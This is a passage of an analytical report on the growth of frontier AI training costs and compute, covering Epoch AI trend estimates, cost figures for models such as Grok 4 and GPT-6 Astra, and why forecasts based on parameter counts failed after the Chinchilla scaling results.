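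Pre-training a model with 95 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 55 times that. OpenAI may use far more active parameters or text than developers of open models. It may also spend much of the compute on stages after pre-training, which Epoch AI's totals include. The public figures are not enough to tell which of these explains the gap.

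### How fast the bill grew

Cottier and colleagues fitted a trend to 41 models, each among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. The amortised cost of the final run, including energy, grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. When they calculated costs from rental prices instead, the factor was 2.5. It was about 2.9 when they excluded models trained on Google's TPUs, whose value they had to estimate. Individual models vary widely around the trend, which explains 58% of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale).

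The forecast that the largest runs would cost a billion dollars by 2027 extends this trend from GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and cost an estimated $40 million to train. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year for 3.8 years, the largest run would cost about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027. The ends of the growth rate's confidence interval give $560 million and $2.3 billion. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year.

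None of Epoch AI's cost estimates had reached $1 billion by the middle of 2026. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) charts the highest estimate in Epoch's database. At the latest observation, in July 2026, the record was roughly ten times GPT-4's. That is a doubling every year, which is the bottom of Cottier and colleagues' interval for annual growth. The 2.4-fold annual trend would have given about $740 million by then.

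Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, is the best-documented of the very expensive runs. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, above the 2.4-fold trend for that date. Calculations based on rental prices and on hardware depreciation both give $490 million, but they use the same estimate of GPU-hours, so their agreement is no evidence that the estimate is right. The GPU-hour estimate rests largely on vague public statements by xAI.

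The estimate of 246 million GPU-hours for Grok 4 may be too low. Epoch AI also estimates that the training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Over 246 million hours, that is 565 teraFLOP/s per GPU, or 57% of the H100's 16-bit peak, compared with Llama's average of 35%. 8-bit arithmetic might explain the difference. At Llama's efficiency and the October 2026 rental price, the same operations would cost $1.1 billion.

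GPT-6 Astra may also have cost more than a billion dollars. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. At the 461 teraFLOP/s that Microsoft got from each GB200, 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP would take 570 million GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on 100,000 GPUs. At the 1,648 teraFLOP/s of NVIDIA's benchmark on the newer GB300, it would take 160 million GPU-hours, or about two months. At the H100's rental price, which is presumably too low for these chips, renting them would cost between $430 million and $1.6 billion. Amortised costs are typically about half of rents, so whether the forecast came true early depends on the speed OpenAI achieved and on whether the cost is measured as rent or amortised.

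Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, faster than Cottier and colleagues found, and that the compute used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. The two rates are consistent, because the computing performance that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023, and 3.5 × 1.5 is about 5. But if the highest training cost had grown 3.5-fold a year from GPT-4's, it would have reached $2.6 billion by July 2026, several times the highest estimate. The 3.5-fold rate describes a group of leading models over several years, and the cost of the most expensive run has risen more slowly since 2023.

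### Three meanings of "prohibitively expensive"

A run can be impractical because no cluster of the day could finish it in a reasonable time. Half of Selene could train Megatron-Turing NLG in 48 days, but training a dense model of the same size on the compute-optimal amount of text would have taken all of Selene about 2.6 years at the speed Smith and colleagues measured. In three months, Selene could have trained a compute-optimal dense model of about 160 billion parameters. A cluster four times as large could have trained a model only twice that size in the same time, because the compute needed grows with the square of the model's size.

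That limit has risen considerably. Meta's run for Llama 3.1 405B used more operations in 2024 than a compute-optimal 520-billion-parameter model needs. Epoch AI estimates on its dashboard that the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Three months there at 35% utilisation would be enough to train a dense model with nearly 6 trillion parameters. Meta's Hyperion site, which Epoch AI expects to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, would raise that to about 9 trillion. These sizes assume that a developer could use the whole site for one run and maintain 35% utilisation, which nobody has shown at that scale.

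"Prohibitively expensive" can also mean beyond the budget of most organisations. GPT-4 and Grok 4 clearly qualify, as does Llama 3.1 405B, at around $84 million to rent the hardware. Buying the hardware raises the barrier further, because it costs ten to a hundred times the value that the run uses up. Cottier and colleagues expected frontier training to become too expensive for all but the best-funded organisations. According to Our World in Data, the seven models with the highest compute estimates in 2026 all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google.

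Budgets vary so much that this sense isn't very informative about dense models in particular. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the rate used in the table, renting H100s to train a compute-optimal dense model with a trillion parameters would cost about $264 million, or roughly two and a half days of that spending. Many companies with much smaller budgets could now pay $1.9 million to repeat Megatron-Turing NLG's training operations, but hardly any would choose that over paying $7.3 million to repeat DeepSeek-V3's.

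The reason they wouldn't is the remaining sense of the phrase, that a run is worse value than another use of the same compute. Every dense run in the table above 100 billion parameters supports it, for two different reasons:

- GPT-3, Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM had too many parameters for their text. GPT-3's compute would have suited a dense model of about 50 billion parameters by the Chinchilla rule, and Chinchilla matched or beat Megatron-Turing NLG with two-thirds of the compute.
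- Llama 3.1 405B had a good split between parameters and tokens, but DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly higher on MMLU for about an eleventh of the GPU-hours.

Comparisons between these runs rely partly on hindsight. DeepSeek-V3 used methods that Meta may not have trusted at that scale, and OpenAI chose GPT-3's size with the help of the best scaling law it then had.

### What forecasters could not extrapolate

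From BERT-Large in October 2018 to Megatron-Turing NLG in October 2021, the parameter count of the largest dense models grew 11.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest would have had 6 trillion parameters in October 2022 and about 70 trillion a year later. Lohn (2023) recalls in *Scaling AI*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that trillion-parameter models seemed "just around the corner" before Chinchilla.

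The trend held for three years because developers kept the training text at around 300 billion tokens, so compute grew only in proportion to parameters. Training a 6-trillion-parameter model on 270 billion tokens would take about 10^25 FLOP, half of GPT-4's compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would take 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP, almost five times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Lohn makes the same comparison in dollars, putting a one-trillion-parameter model at about $25 million on the old trend and $650 million on Chinchilla's. Once text has to grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so a 5-fold yearly rise in compute allows dense models to grow only about 2.2-fold a year.

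Parameter counts also stopped indicating how much compute a run had used. MAI-Base-1 has the most parameters in the table but took a sixth of Llama's compute. PaLM and Megatron-Turing NLG are nearly the same size, but PaLM took three times as much compute. Lohn concluded in 2023 that compute was the better measure. He also tried to estimate GPT-4's size from the $100 million that OpenAI was said to have spent on it, and got a dense model of 369 to 520 billion parameters. He doubted this estimate because a developer that has to serve a model to customers has a reason to make it smaller.

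Forecasts from the 2.4-fold cost trend were within a factor of two of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 in 2025 and of the record in July 2026, whereas forecasts from the parameter trend were wrong by orders of magnitude within two years. Extrapolations of compute were less accurate when forecasters tied them to particular releases. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. The GPT-5 that OpenAI released in 2025 used less. A year later, GPT-6 Astra came close to that figure, counting all its stages of training.

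Lohn also saw signs in 2023 that compute growth was slowing, and he was partly right. The record for training compute has risen about threefold a year since GPT-4, compared with fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020. Either rate could change if Epoch AI revises its estimates for the newest models.
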